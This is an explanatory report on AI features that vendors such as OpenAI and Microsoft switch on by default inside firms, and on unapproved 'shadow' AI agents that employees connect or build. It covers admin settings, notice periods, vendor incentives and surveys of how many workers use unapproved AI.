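# AI features switched on by default and unapproved AI agents inside firms

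## What are default-on AI features and shadow agents?

Default-on AI features are AI functions that a vendor adds to software its customers already use, and that stay active or available unless someone switches them off. Shadow agents are AI systems that employees use for work without approval and that can take actions, such as sending email or changing files. In both cases, software built on a language model (the kind of text-producing AI behind ChatGPT) handles the firm's data and sometimes acts on its behalf, though nobody responsible for the firm's systems chose it.

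### Four routes into a firm

At a hypothetical accountancy firm with 200 staff, the partners compared several research tools for tax law last year, had a lawyer read the contract and bought one. The staff also have a Copilot Chat button in Outlook, which the partners never discussed. Microsoft includes this chatbot at no additional cost in most of its business subscriptions and pins it by default for most eligible users. A payroll clerk has connected an outside agent to her work mailbox, where it sorts questions from clients and answers the easy ones. A junior auditor asked a coding agent to write a program to chase late invoices, and since March it has checked the ledger every night and emailed whoever owes money.

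These four routes are purchase, vendor activation, employee connection and employee building, and they differ in who made the decision. The partners chose the tax tool and know whom to ring when it fails. Microsoft chose to put Copilot Chat in front of the staff, and the firm can only undo that choice if someone notices it. The clerk chose the mailbox agent. It is harder to say who chose what in the invoice program, because the auditor asked for reminders but a coding agent worked out how to read the ledger and whom to email, and the auditor may never have looked at the code.

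A single product can bring AI into a firm by several routes. A firm that buys ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, now also gets dots, assistants that take on ongoing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that employees can build themselves, connect to company apps and run on a schedule. At launch, these were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. An administrator who does so has approved the tool for building agents, but probably hasn't reviewed each agent employees make.

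### Tenants, permission grants and agents

Most business software runs on the vendor's computers, where each customer firm has a tenant, meaning its own separate account and settings. The person who controls those settings is the administrator. The meaning of "tenant" varies a little. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart*, the tenant holds a company's sign-in and identity settings, while people chat in a workspace with its own members and permissions. Administrators have a lot of control over a tenant, but using it can take some work. Under Microsoft's instructions, an administrator who wants to remove Copilot Chat for staff has to unpin it, restrict the Copilot app in the Microsoft 365 admin center, restrict it again in Teams, and then set a policy for the Edge browser.

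The payroll clerk's agent is outside the tenant that holds the mailbox, so it needs a permission grant, which is a user's or administrator's consent for an app to read or change data in an account. Most grants use OAuth, a standard that lets an app access an account without the user's password. When the clerk presses "connect", the mail provider lists the permissions the agent's maker has requested. If she accepts, the provider issues a token, a digital key that the agent presents each time it fetches mail. The token keeps working after the clerk has gone home or forgotten about the agent, until it expires or someone revokes it.

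Some permissions need an administrator's consent, which then covers the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes how to connect ChatGPT to Microsoft's mail, calendar and file services. An administrator of Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, sees the selected permissions and can accept the whole request or cancel it, but cannot approve permissions individually on the confirmation screen. The Entra administrator and the person who runs the firm's ChatGPT workspace may be different people, so neither necessarily sees the whole decision. Changing the firm's ChatGPT policy on future actions does not remove consent that Microsoft or Google has already recorded.

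The clerk connected an agent, not just a chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes the two this way: "A chatbot answers; an agent acts." Under the paper's working definition, an agent reaches a language model, over the internet or on the local machine, and runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It also has tools for carrying out those actions, such as a browser, the file system or a command line.

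When an employee asks a chatbot about an overdue invoice, it writes a reminder, which the employee reads before deciding whether to send it. An agent looks up the invoice, writes the reminder, sends it, reads the bounce message and tries another address. After each step, the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. If the model misreads the ledger, the employee can catch the mistake in the chatbot's draft, but the agent will have already emailed it to the client.

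This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines, but it excludes some things that people loosely call agents. The auditor's invoice program is an agent only if it uses a model each night to decide what to do. If the coding agent wrote an ordinary program with fixed rules, the program that runs every night contains no AI, even though an AI wrote it.

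Canale and Soulis think agents differ from earlier unapproved software because they leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, some of which are themselves agents and can produce more. They argue that growth becomes exponential once these agents multiply faster than the firm retires them. This claim comes from a model with stated assumptions, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured this growth. The mechanism seems plausible, but how fast it operates in real firms is unknown.

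### What "on" can mean

The phrase "on by default" can refer to at least four separate settings:

1. The feature is available. The tenant's settings allow people to use it.
2. The feature is active for a user. The button is there, or the software is installed, and it works for that person without further setup.
3. The feature can reach data. Someone has given it access to mail, files or other records.
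4. The feature can act without asking. It sends, edits or deletes, and no person confirms the step.

ChatGPT's controls for businesses treat installing a plugin, using an app and acting without asking as separate permissions. OpenAI explains that an employee may have a plugin installed (a plugin bundles instructions with connections to apps) and still be unable to use the app inside it. Consent from Microsoft or Google does not enable any action within ChatGPT. Under the "Always ask" setting, ChatGPT checks with the user before it reads or changes anything in a connected app. Intermediate settings let it read without asking, or take steps that it rates as low-risk. The most permissive setting is "Allow all actions", which OpenAI says carries elevated risk and leaves out of the standard menu for a whole workspace.

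ChatGPT for Word, a sidebar that drafts and revises documents, shows how much the four settings can differ. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give 1 October 2026 as the date from which access would be on by default. But an employee also needs a Microsoft add-in, which the firm's Microsoft 365 administrator has to allow. In a firm where neither step had been taken, the feature was available on 2 October, but no employee had the sidebar, and it could not read or change any documents. In a firm whose staff already used the same add-in in Excel and PowerPoint, OpenAI's switch may have been all that was still needed to give ChatGPT access to everyone's Word documents. The same default had different effects because of other settings, some of them in Microsoft's products.

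Copilot Chat is further along because it is both available and, for most eligible users, active. Microsoft describes it as grounded in the web, whereas the separately licensed Microsoft 365 Copilot also draws on work data. In the Edge browser, Copilot Chat can also use the page a person has open, where the settings allow it. For this product, then, "Copilot is on by default" does not mean that an assistant is reading the whole firm's files.

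Agent failures depend most on whether a feature reaches data and acts without approval. An unused feature can't misread a ledger, and one that needs approval before sending each email gives a person the chance to stop it, though that person may not read the request properly.

Each of the four settings can be opt-in, meaning off until someone agrees, or opt-out, meaning on until someone refuses. Which term applies can depend on whose choice is being described. Computer History lets ChatGPT on a Mac draw on what a person has been doing in selected apps and websites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*, an administrator has to enable it before any employee can choose it, so it is opt-in for both the firm and the employee. If the administrator's agreement were enough, it would be opt-in for the firm but, at best, opt-out for its employees. The demand that "AI should be opt-in"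 is therefore incomplete without the setting and the person who must agree.

### Where shadow AI begins

Shadow AI takes its name from shadow IT, an older problem. Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, used that term for hardware, software and other solutions that employees use inside an organisation and that "have not received any formal IT department approval". Shadow AI is shadow IT that consists of AI tools, and a shadow agent is shadow AI that takes actions. On these definitions, the accountancy firm's tax tool is not shadow IT, and the clerk's mailbox agent is a shadow agent. The auditor's program is shadow IT, but it is shadow AI only if an AI model runs inside it.

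The definition is harder to apply when a vendor turns on a feature. Suppose the firm approved its document system three years ago, and the vendor now adds an agent that can rename, move and share files. The IT department never approved the agent, which did not exist when it approved the system. On a strict reading of Silic and Back, the firm has therefore acquired shadow IT without any employee doing anything.

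Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Several said that vendors were in effect "turning [features] on" inside approved tools, and one said that the mention of AI could be "embedded in small text". The researchers count such unassessed features as one of three pathways for shadow AI.

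That reading is defensible, but it groups problems that have different remedies. An employee who uses the document agent has broken no rule and hidden nothing. The administrator never had to approve the agent because the vendor shipped it switched on, so shipping it switched off would fix that problem. But no default setting in the document system would have stopped the payroll clerk from connecting her mailbox to another tool. So it seems better to call the overnight agent a default-on feature and keep "shadow" for tools that employees bring in themselves.

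Some cases fit neither label because the tool is approved and the user is entitled to see the data, but nobody has assessed that particular use. One of the Australian interviewees described staff using technology in this way. Another raised AI analysis that reveals a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

The other awkward case is a personal account. Suppose a tax adviser pays for her own ChatGPT subscription and uses it on client letters, and her manager knows and is pleased with the results. On Silic and Back's wording this is shadow AI, because she has her manager's informal approval but not the IT department's formal approval. A review of 107 studies that Canale and Soulis cite treats covertness as a defining feature of shadow IT, but it means covertness towards the IT organisation, not towards a manager. In practice, the adviser's account is outside the firm's tenant, so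 the firm's administrator can't set its permissions or close it when she leaves. Her manager's knowledge is relevant to whether she deserves blame, but has little bearing on where the clients' data went.

The firm can regain some control. If a ChatGPT Enterprise customer asks, OpenAI will stop people from linking work accounts on services such as Gmail or SharePoint to a personal ChatGPT workspace. This protection covers only new connections to a fixed list of apps, and it doesn't stop the adviser from pasting in text.

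Despite the attention to agents, it is unclear how much unapproved AI use involves them rather than people chatting. The remaining pathways that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify are staff using public AI services and technically able staff installing or building their own tools, which roughly match employee connection and employee building. Yet the interviewees knew of no shadow agents. "It's just chat", one said. They were senior people speaking about tightly regulated organisations, and many said they could see little of their colleagues' AI use. Their answers are decent evidence that unapproved AI in that setting was usually chat, but weak evidence that ordinary firms have no shadow agents. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026, so they are also already some months old.

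### Who decides, and whether the default matters

The underlying questions are who decides which AI runs inside a firm and whether changing the default would change the harm. In the accountancy firm, the partners, Microsoft, a clerk and an auditor all make such decisions. An opt-in mandate, a legal rule that AI features must stay off until the customer switches them on, would only move Microsoft's decision to the firm's administrator. It would not change what the clerk and the auditor do.

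Whether the rule would make the firm safer depends on its exposure, the expected loss from agent failures, which is the number of people who run agents multiplied by the expected loss per person. If administrators leave new features off, fewer people run the vendor's agents. If they switch everything on anyway, the rule adds a step without reducing exposure. Employees who find the approved feature off may also turn to an unapproved tool. The total number of people running agents might then barely change, while the loss per person rises because nobody at the firm has set the tool's permissions or is in a position to notice when it goes wrong. One of the Australian interviewees expected roughly this, saying that staff whose employer doesn't supply the tools will "find a way to get the tools".

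## How do vendors switch AI features on inside firms?

Vendors mostly switch on AI features by changing a setting on a date announced in advance. In recent cases at OpenAI and Microsoft, the feature comes on in every eligible firm whose administrator has not chosen otherwise. The administrator can usually turn it off again, but may have only two weeks to read the notice, find the setting and make a decision before the feature goes live.

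### OpenAI's dots

Dots are a good example because they can do a lot and OpenAI changed their default in November 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026), describes them as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. Employees can message it from ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

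At launch, large organisations could use dots only as a beta that an administrator had to enable. According to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), OpenAI then ran an "admin preview" from 4 November, during which dots were off unless an administrator enabled them for an employee's role. On 18 November OpenAI changed the default, and dots now "become available by default unless your admin opts out" (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). This applies to eligible workspaces on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, except those that store data or run models in the United Arab Emirates.

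The change affected only availability, one of the four meanings of "on". Each employee still has to create a dot (one per person), connect apps to it and choose what it may do on its own. If the accountancy firm's administrator did nothing, the firm had no new working agents on the morning of 18 November, and it has gained some since only if employees created them.

However, availability was the setting that let the administrator decide. Before 18 November, the payroll clerk needed the administrator's agreement to run a dot. Now she can create one, connect it to her mailbox and let it answer clients if the workspace's security and app settings allow it. Those settings may predate dots. The remaining steps slow the process, but the person who wants the agent is the one who takes them.

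To opt out, an administrator opens the workspace settings, finds the workspace default under permissions and turns off "Use dots". Some employees may still have access afterwards. Digital Matters points out that an employee can hold several roles, and one role that grants dots gives access even when another turns them off. Suppose the junior auditor belongs both to general staff and to a data team for which someone enabled dots during the preview. If the administrator later turns dots off for general staff only, the auditor keeps access. OpenAI tells administrators to review people's effective permissions before and after the switch.

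OpenAI also changed the pricing at very short notice. In early November, its help article listed 18 November as the start of billing, the same day as the new default. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) compares the article as it stood on 16 and 19 November. By 19 November, OpenAI had moved the start of billing to 14 January 2027 and dropped an option to pay by consumption, leaving a flat rate that depends on the type of work, with no published dollar figure. Firms gained eight weeks of free use, though work that a dot hands to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or to ChatGPT Work, which produces documents and uses connected apps, already costs the standard rate. A bill can prompt a finance director to ask what a product is, so a free default-on period probably gets less scrutiny than a paid one.

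Another default, automatic account creation, can widen the effect. OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* says this setting gives people an account when they sign in with an email address at the company's verified domain. It is on by default for the first eligible workspace in a new Enterprise tenant. Each new account takes up a full seat under the firm's normal billing terms and gets the workspace's default access to tools. An uninvited employee can sign in, occupy a paid seat and create a dot if the administrator of a new tenant has verified the domain, linked it to the workspace and left the other settings unchanged.

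OpenAI doesn't follow one rule for everything it releases, so administrators can't safely assume that the next release will work like the last. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Word to Enterprise customers on 17 September 2026, two weeks before access became the default, which was about as much notice as dots had. GPT-6 reached the ordinary chat window on 7 October without a new preview period, under the setting that administrators had already chosen for GPT-6 Sol. A week earlier, administrators had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol themselves. ChatGPT Work is on for members by default unless an owner or administrator turns it off.

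### Microsoft's methods

Microsoft gave a similar notice period for a change that employees might not have seen. On 9 July, in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), it told administrators about a new setting that lets Copilot use models running on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The setting was off at first, but for eligible customers it would switch on automatically on 24 July, 15 days later, unless an administrator selected "No users".

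Copilot already used OpenAI's models, which Microsoft ran in its own Azure cloud, and that arrangement continued. The setting changed which company processed some of the prompts. OpenAI became a subprocessor, meaning a company that a vendor engages to process its customers' personal data. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four meanings of "on", because Copilot could reach the same files as before, but another company might now handle what it found in them. Microsoft said the reason was quicker access to new models, and it warned that firms choosing "No users" might lose some Copilot features.

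Microsoft also plans to override some firms' choices about Anthropic's Claude models. In December 2025 it announced that these models would be on by default for many commercial customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) notes that this excluded the EU, the UK and EFTA countries such as Norway. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) says the default will reach tenants there that have made no selection on 9 December 2026. On the same day, Microsoft will retire an option that let firms allow Claude only in the Copilot built into Microsoft 365 apps. Firms that chose it will be moved to "All users" unless they act, while existing choices of all users, no users or named groups will stay in place. Broadening a setting that a firm deliberately chose is harder to defend than setting a default for firms that never chose.

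A vendor can also release a preview as opt-in and later make it opt-out. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* describes such a plan for SharePoint, the Microsoft product in which many firms keep shared documents and internal websites. Microsoft planned to change the default for one setting from "NoSites" to "AllSites", starting in mid-June 2026. Employees with a Copilot licence would then see a floating button, and those with editing rights could ask Copilot to reorganise a document library, build a site or update documents.

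Switching on Copilot in SharePoint goes further than the dots rollout in one respect, because employees don't have to create an agent or connect an app. Copilot works with whatever they can already view or edit, so a single switch makes it available, displays its button and gives it access to data. However, employees still have to ask Copilot for something, whereas a dot can look for work by itself.

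The old default also complicated opting out of the SharePoint change, because before June the value was "NoSites" both in firms that had considered the feature and declined it and in firms that had never looked. Microsoft said that existing opt-outs should survive, but an administrator who checked in May, saw "NoSites" and was satisfied would have left no record of a decision. Tobias Asböck, the engineer who wrote the post, said he would "not trust the Microsoft rollout". He recommended that administrators who had never changed the setting run a command to set "NoSites" again, even though it already had that value, and check it from mid-June.

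Vendors sometimes remove one of the controls that firms can use to turn an AI feature off. Until this year, firms could control Copilot in Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey tool, in two places. The people who ran the surveys could turn it off in Glint for a particular survey programme or role, and there was also a central control for Viva products. Copilot worked only if both controls were on. On 27 January, Microsoft (2026) said it would remove the Glint controls during March, set Copilot to on at that level and leave the central control as the only one.

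Copilot would turn on in Glint for any firm that had turned it off there but had never changed the central control. The decision would also pass from Glint's service administrators to the tenant's administrators. That matters because survey comments can be sensitive, and whoever told staff how the firm would use their comments may no longer control the setting. Microsoft argued that having two controls caused "unnecessary admin friction" and that having one would make governance clearer. The argument has some merit, since administrators are less likely to miss a setting when they only have to check one place. But Microsoft could have simplified the controls and kept each firm's existing choice. Its message also advised administrators to keep Copilot enabled for all Glint users, so that they would benefit from coming improvements.

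Microsoft takes a gentler approach with Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out work in several steps. schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork* reports that it is off by default and that an administrator must set up usage-based billing before anyone can use it. From the end of January 2027, Microsoft plans to make Cowork and two similar products, Code and Autopilot, visible to employees with a Copilot licence. Employees will then be able to request Cowork, but its visibility does not authorise paid use, according to a reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Cannot Access Cowork*. Administrators who receive many requests may find it hard to keep refusing them.

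### How much notice firms get

The table compares these products with Microsoft Scout, an agent that stays off until a firm asks for it.

| Feature | Default | Who can change it | Notice given | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots in ChatGPT Enterprise | Available since 18 November 2026 | ChatGPT administrator; each employee decides whether to create one | Two-week preview | High: works between conversations, through connected apps |
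| ChatGPT for Word | Available since 1 October 2026 | ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 administrators | Two weeks | Drafts and revises documents on request |
| OpenAI-operated models in Copilot | On from 24 July 2026, as scheduled | Microsoft 365 administrator | 15 days | None added; another company runs the model |
| Copilot in SharePoint | On from mid-June 2026, as planned | SharePoint administrator | Advance notice, without an exact day | Edits documents, libraries and sites on request |
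| Copilot in Viva Glint | On from March 2026, as planned | Tenant administrators, no longer Glint's service administrators | About five weeks | Low: gives managers insights from survey data |
| Copilot Cowork | Off; visible from the end of January 2027 | Administrator who controls billing | About eight weeks before it becomes visible | High: carries out work in several steps |
| Microsoft Scout | Off | Administrator, who must opt in and sign an attestation | None needed | High: acts across mail, chat and files |

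How much notice vendors give has little to do with what the feature can do. Glint's administrators had five weeks to prepare for a tool that interprets survey results, while ChatGPT administrators had two weeks to prepare for an agent with its own computer. Two weeks may be plenty for a bank with a team that reads vendors' announcements every morning. At the accountancy firm, one person might look after the laptops, the phones and every software subscription, and could be on holiday for the full two weeks.

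These notices also arrive among many others. ChangePilot's roundup for December lists ten Microsoft 365 changes and marks only one as optional; the other nine call for some decision, review or new guidance for staff. ChangePilot sells software for tracking such changes, so it has an interest in making the job look burdensome, but the changes it lists are Microsoft's. Microsoft can also revise a notice after an administrator has read it. It revised its July message about OpenAI's models five days after publishing it, and its Message Center shows only the current version. An independent archive has kept a copy of the earlier text.

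Vendors may release a feature before they offer a way to turn it off completely. In September, Asböck (2026) reported in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* that Microsoft "now lets administrators disable Copilot Chat for all users". By then, many of the affected employees were already familiar with the chatbot.

OpenAI and Microsoft publish their defaults and dates in some detail. Smaller vendors may disclose less, and a firm's payroll or case-management software could gain an AI feature announced only in a line of the release notes.

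### Defaults that stay off

Neither company switches on every AI feature. Scout is an always-on personal agent that runs on an employee's computer and acts in Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest September 2026* (2026) reproduces its terms, which require an administrator to enable it, enrol the firm, set device policies and attest to understanding the arrangement, "due to data flows outside Microsoft 365". Eligible employees also need a separate GitHub Copilot licence, which covers the billing.

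OpenAI keeps an improved version of ChatGPT's memory off in its healthcare and regulated workspaces. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the feature isn't covered by the customer's business associate agreement, the contract that American health-privacy law requires before a supplier may handle patients' data. Anthropic's models aren't available in Microsoft's Copilot for government and sovereign clouds, according to itelio's *(Updated) Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces Microsoft's message.

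The vendors give reasons about where data goes, what the contract covers and who pays, but say much less about how likely an agent is to make a mistake. Scout and dots are both always-on agents that act in a person's accounts, yet Scout is off until a firm signs up for it, while dots are available until a firm objects. A dot is powerful enough to do damage, so a more likely reason for the difference is that it runs in the cloud of a vendor the firm already has a contract with, whereas Scout takes data outside the service the firm agreed to.

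A few defaults seem to reflect caution about what an agent or its user might do. In Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI keeps tasks off by default if they are triggered by an event rather than by a person's request or a schedule. It also lets administrators decide who may create and share Sites, small web applications that employees build in ChatGPT, before Sites are enabled. Publishing a Site to the public requires a separate permission, which is off by default.

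Vendors can also let customers refuse future features in advance. OpenAI's *K-12 Workspace Settings*, a guide for American schools, points administrators to a "launch access" control and advises them to keep upcoming features off until they are ready to pilot them. For a school that does this, new features become opt-in. The available settings vary by plan, but the control suggests that a vendor could offer firms the same protection without rebuilding its products. Customers would still have to find the control, and the firms most likely to miss an announcement about a new feature are likely to overlook the control as well.

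### Why vendors prefer "on"

Microsoft is fairly open about wanting more use of Copilot. It publishes a list of ten recommended settings that it says "improve adoption, satisfaction, and retention". One pins the Copilot app to the Windows taskbar, which Microsoft says reduces friction and increases adoption. Another makes Microsoft's own agents available. The guidance describes good configuration as a way to move tenants "from at-risk to healthy states". It also lists governance and compliance among the benefits, but its wording suggests that Microsoft is watching whether customers use what they have bought. OpenAI uses similar language in its analytics for administrators, which include a measure of adoption called "Workplace health".

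How a vendor earns money from the use of an AI feature depends on the pricing. A Microsoft 365 Copilot licence costs a fixed amount per person and includes Copilot Chat and several ready-made agents, according to itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today*, another copy of a Microsoft message. Microsoft earns no extra fee when staff use those features more, and the added use takes computing power, but a firm whose staff use Copilot every day is more likely to renew. Cowork isn't included in the licence, so each task can bring in money. Microsoft therefore has a reason to promote it but can't easily switch it on for everyone, because the customer first has to agree to pay. This may be why Cowork gets a visible button and a request form.

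Dots combine the two approaches. They are available by default and free until 13 January, after which OpenAI bills for "all enabled dots". By then some employees will have handed regular work to theirs, and an administrator who turns dots off will take away a tool they rely on. OpenAI hasn't described the free period as a way to build that reliance, and it has a decent reason to delay charging, since the product is new and its prices are unsettled. Whatever the reason, the effect on a firm that does nothing would be much the same.

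Vendors also compete for the same employees. An accountant with Word open may have both Microsoft's Copilot and a ChatGPT sidebar from OpenAI, and will probably keep using whichever helped first. Microsoft now offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic inside Copilot, which gives staff less reason to leave for those companies' own products. OpenAI lets people reach dots from inside Microsoft Teams. Neither company says it sets defaults to keep staff away from a rival, but that is a fairly safe inference from what they sell.

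It is much harder to estimate how many more people use a feature because the vendor switched it on. Microsoft reports that correctly configured tenants "show measurable improvements in usage, engagement, and satisfaction". But firms that follow its recommendations probably also want their staff to use Copilot and train them to do so, so some of the improvement would have happened with any settings.

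A better test would follow the same firms through a change of default. Claude's arrival in Copilot would allow this, because the default reached American and British firms about a year apart and Microsoft presumably has the usage records. For dots, it would be useful to count separately the employees who may create one, those who have done so and those whose dot can act without asking. A firm could make a rough comparison itself by exporting ChatGPT Enterprise's usage report for each user and looking at the weeks before and after 18 November. Research on defaults in other settings suggests there would be some effect, but it may differ between an agent that each employee has to set up and a button that appears automatically.

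### The case for default-on

The best argument for switching features on is that employees get a tool the firm can supervise. If the payroll clerk sorts her mail with a dot in the firm's ChatGPT workspace instead of an outside agent she connected herself, the administrator can limit which apps it reaches, change her role, or close her account when she leaves. OpenAI also gives Enterprise customers access to message logs through its compliance service, including chats that an employee has locked with a PIN to keep them out of the ordinary history.

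OpenAI also moves some personal use into the firm's workspace. When an Enterprise customer with a verified domain adds certain employees who already have a personal ChatGPT workspace, those employees must migrate or deactivate it before they can join the company's workspace. Since 23 October 2026, they have had seven days to do so, and they can export their conversations during that time. The approved account replaces their personal one, but for anyone who signed up with a private email address, it may be an additional account.

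A tool that is off by default may stay off in firms where it would have been useful and fairly safe, because the administrator is too busy to change the setting. An opt-in default, like an opt-out one, therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has weighed the risks and made a decision.

But logs and role permissions help a firm supervise a tool only if someone reads the logs and sets the permissions. A firm that had dots switched on because nobody saw the notice is unlikely to be reviewing what those dots do. The argument for default-on is strongest for large firms with attentive administrators, but those firms would have made a decision under any default.

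The argument also assumes that employees would otherwise use unapproved tools. If the clerk would have kept sorting her own mail, switching the feature on by default creates a new risk for the firm.

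## How many employees use AI without approval, and why?

Many employees use AI at work without approval, but estimates range from about a fifth of workers to nearly four fifths. The surveys suggest that between a third and a half of people with desk jobs at large firms have done it at least once, and perhaps a fifth do it regularly. The figures for agents are much less reliable, because most surveys cover "AI tools" in general and count someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot the same as a payroll clerk who uses an agent in her mailbox.

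### Okta's survey

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* is one of the more detailed recent surveys. Okta sells software that controls who or what can sign in to a firm's systems. In March 2026, the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries for Okta. The executives had authority over IT, security, data or engineering. The workers had technical jobs or worked in areas such as sales, marketing and accounting, and all of them had worked with AI in the previous three months.

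Just over half of the workers (52%) said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from their IT or security team, and 24% said they did so regularly. Yet 90% of the executives were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools its employees used, and 95% were confident that employees used AI responsibly.

Executives probably do have a blind spot about unapproved AI use, as Okta concludes, but the survey can't show how large it is. Apprize360 recruited executives and workers separately, so the confident executives and the workers who used AI without approval mostly worked at different firms. An executive could also be confident because the firm's monitoring detects a lot of unapproved use. Asking executives what share of their own staff used unapproved tools, and then asking those staff, would have been more informative.

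The executives' trust in responsible use is harder to defend, because among workers who used unapproved tools, more than 20% had given login details or passwords to an AI tool in the past six months, and 39% had shared confidential company documents. Among executives, 65% called their AI policies very clear, but only 43% of workers agreed.

The results varied widely by country. In the United States 67% of workers had used AI without approval, followed by nearly 60% in Australia, 55% in the UK, 50% in Canada, 48% in Japan, 32% in Germany and 31% in France. France and Germany each supplied about 10% of the people surveyed. If the workers were spread across countries like the whole sample, only about 49 came from each of these two countries, and chance alone could shift the French figure by 13 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the United States and France is too large to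 be due to chance, but the gap between the United States and the UK may not be.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace IT services, produced the lowest estimate. It surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, between one-fifth and one-third of these employees use AI without the IT department's oversight.

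That range is oddly imprecise for such a large survey. In the same research, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools and 31% said it provided no training. These figures are close to the two ends of the range. According to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, Lenovo divides workers into those with IT-managed tools, training and oversight and those who rely on consumer services. So Lenovo may have inferred the range from what employers provide, without asking people whether they had used an unapproved tool. If so, the range leaves out everyone who has an approved tool but also uses an unapproved one.

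Lawrence's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports on a survey of 1,000 American office workers for IBM, in which 80% use AI in their jobs and only 22% rely exclusively on tools from their employer. If the 22% is a share of everyone surveyed, 58% use at least one outside tool, and their employers may have approved some of those. The highest estimate of unapproved use, 78%, comes from subtracting the 22% from 100%, which is misleading because a fifth of the workers don't use AI at all.

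Three more surveys fall in between. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to stop data leaving a firm, found that 49% of 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned. Janke (2026) reports a figure of 66% in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, from a survey for PagerDuty, a software company. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* puts the share at 71% of British employees.

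| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, reported by HCAMag | 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations, 12 countries | AI use outside IT's oversight | 20% to 33% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees at larger firms, UK and US | Using tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers who had recently used AI, seven countries | Ever using AI without explicit approval from IT or security | 52%; 24% regularly |
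| PagerDuty, reported by Janke | 1,250 office professionals outside IT, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, four countries | Using AI while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 employees, UK | Ever using an unapproved consumer AI tool at work | 71%; 51% weekly |
| IBM, reported by Lawrence | 1,000 office workers familiar with AI tools, US | Not relying solely on the employer's tools | 58% to 78%, depending on the base |

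The figures differ partly because the surveys sampled different people. Okta left out anyone who hadn't used AI recently, and IBM left out people who weren't familiar with AI tools, so both would tend to get higher figures than a survey of all employees. But sampling can't explain all of the difference. Microsoft's figure is 16 points higher than Okta's figure for British AI users, even though Microsoft's sample looks the closest to an ordinary workforce, with at least 500 people from the public sector and at least 100 each from retail, education, and health and social care.

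The surveys also used different meanings of "unapproved". Okta asked about use without explicit approval from IT or security. The tax adviser whose manager is happy for her to use her own ChatGPT account would have to answer yes. Anyone at the accountancy firm who pressed the Copilot Chat button would arguably have to answer yes too, since nobody there ever approved it. PagerDuty's question was narrower, because it covered only people who thought they were breaking a rule.

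A narrower question should give a lower figure, so PagerDuty's 66% is surprising. Janke describes it in one place as a share of office professionals and in another as a share of those who have used AI. She also reports that 48% of employees who used AI outside company policy faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If both figures are right, about a third of these workers have faced formal consequences over AI (0.66 × 0.48 = 0.32). That is hard to believe of office staff at large companies, which suggests that some people interpreted the questions loosely.

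Using the free version of a company-approved tool is another grey area, and BlackFog found that 34% of its respondents did so. An employee might well think ChatGPT is approved because the firm pays for it, even when using a personal account that the firm's administrator can't see.

The figures also depend heavily on how often employees use unapproved AI. Okta's figure for regular use is less than half its figure for people who have ever done it, and Microsoft's falls from 71% who have ever done it to 51% who do it weekly. Regular users matter most for a firm's exposure, because somebody who once tried an unapproved chatbot to shorten an email adds almost nothing to the expected loss. Akamai, an internet security company, reports that a relatively small group of heavy users accounts for much of the AI use at work, and that these people are also more likely to upload files and share sensitive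 information.

Some people probably hide their AI use from researchers as well as from their employers, which would make survey estimates too low. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk hearing that it wasn't allowed, and the share was 47% at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. The effect may be modest, because an online questionnaire is less threatening than a conversation with the IT department.

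However, every one of these surveys had a sponsor with something to sell to worried firms, and so a commercial interest in high figures. Okta advises readers to assume that shadow AI exists and recommends its own tool for finding it. Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses, concludes that "only enterprise-grade AI" will do. Outside research firms ran most of the surveys, and there is no sign that anyone invented results. But a sponsor can influence the questions and choose which result to headline. Okta led with the 52% who had ever used an unapproved tool rather than the 24% who did so regularly.

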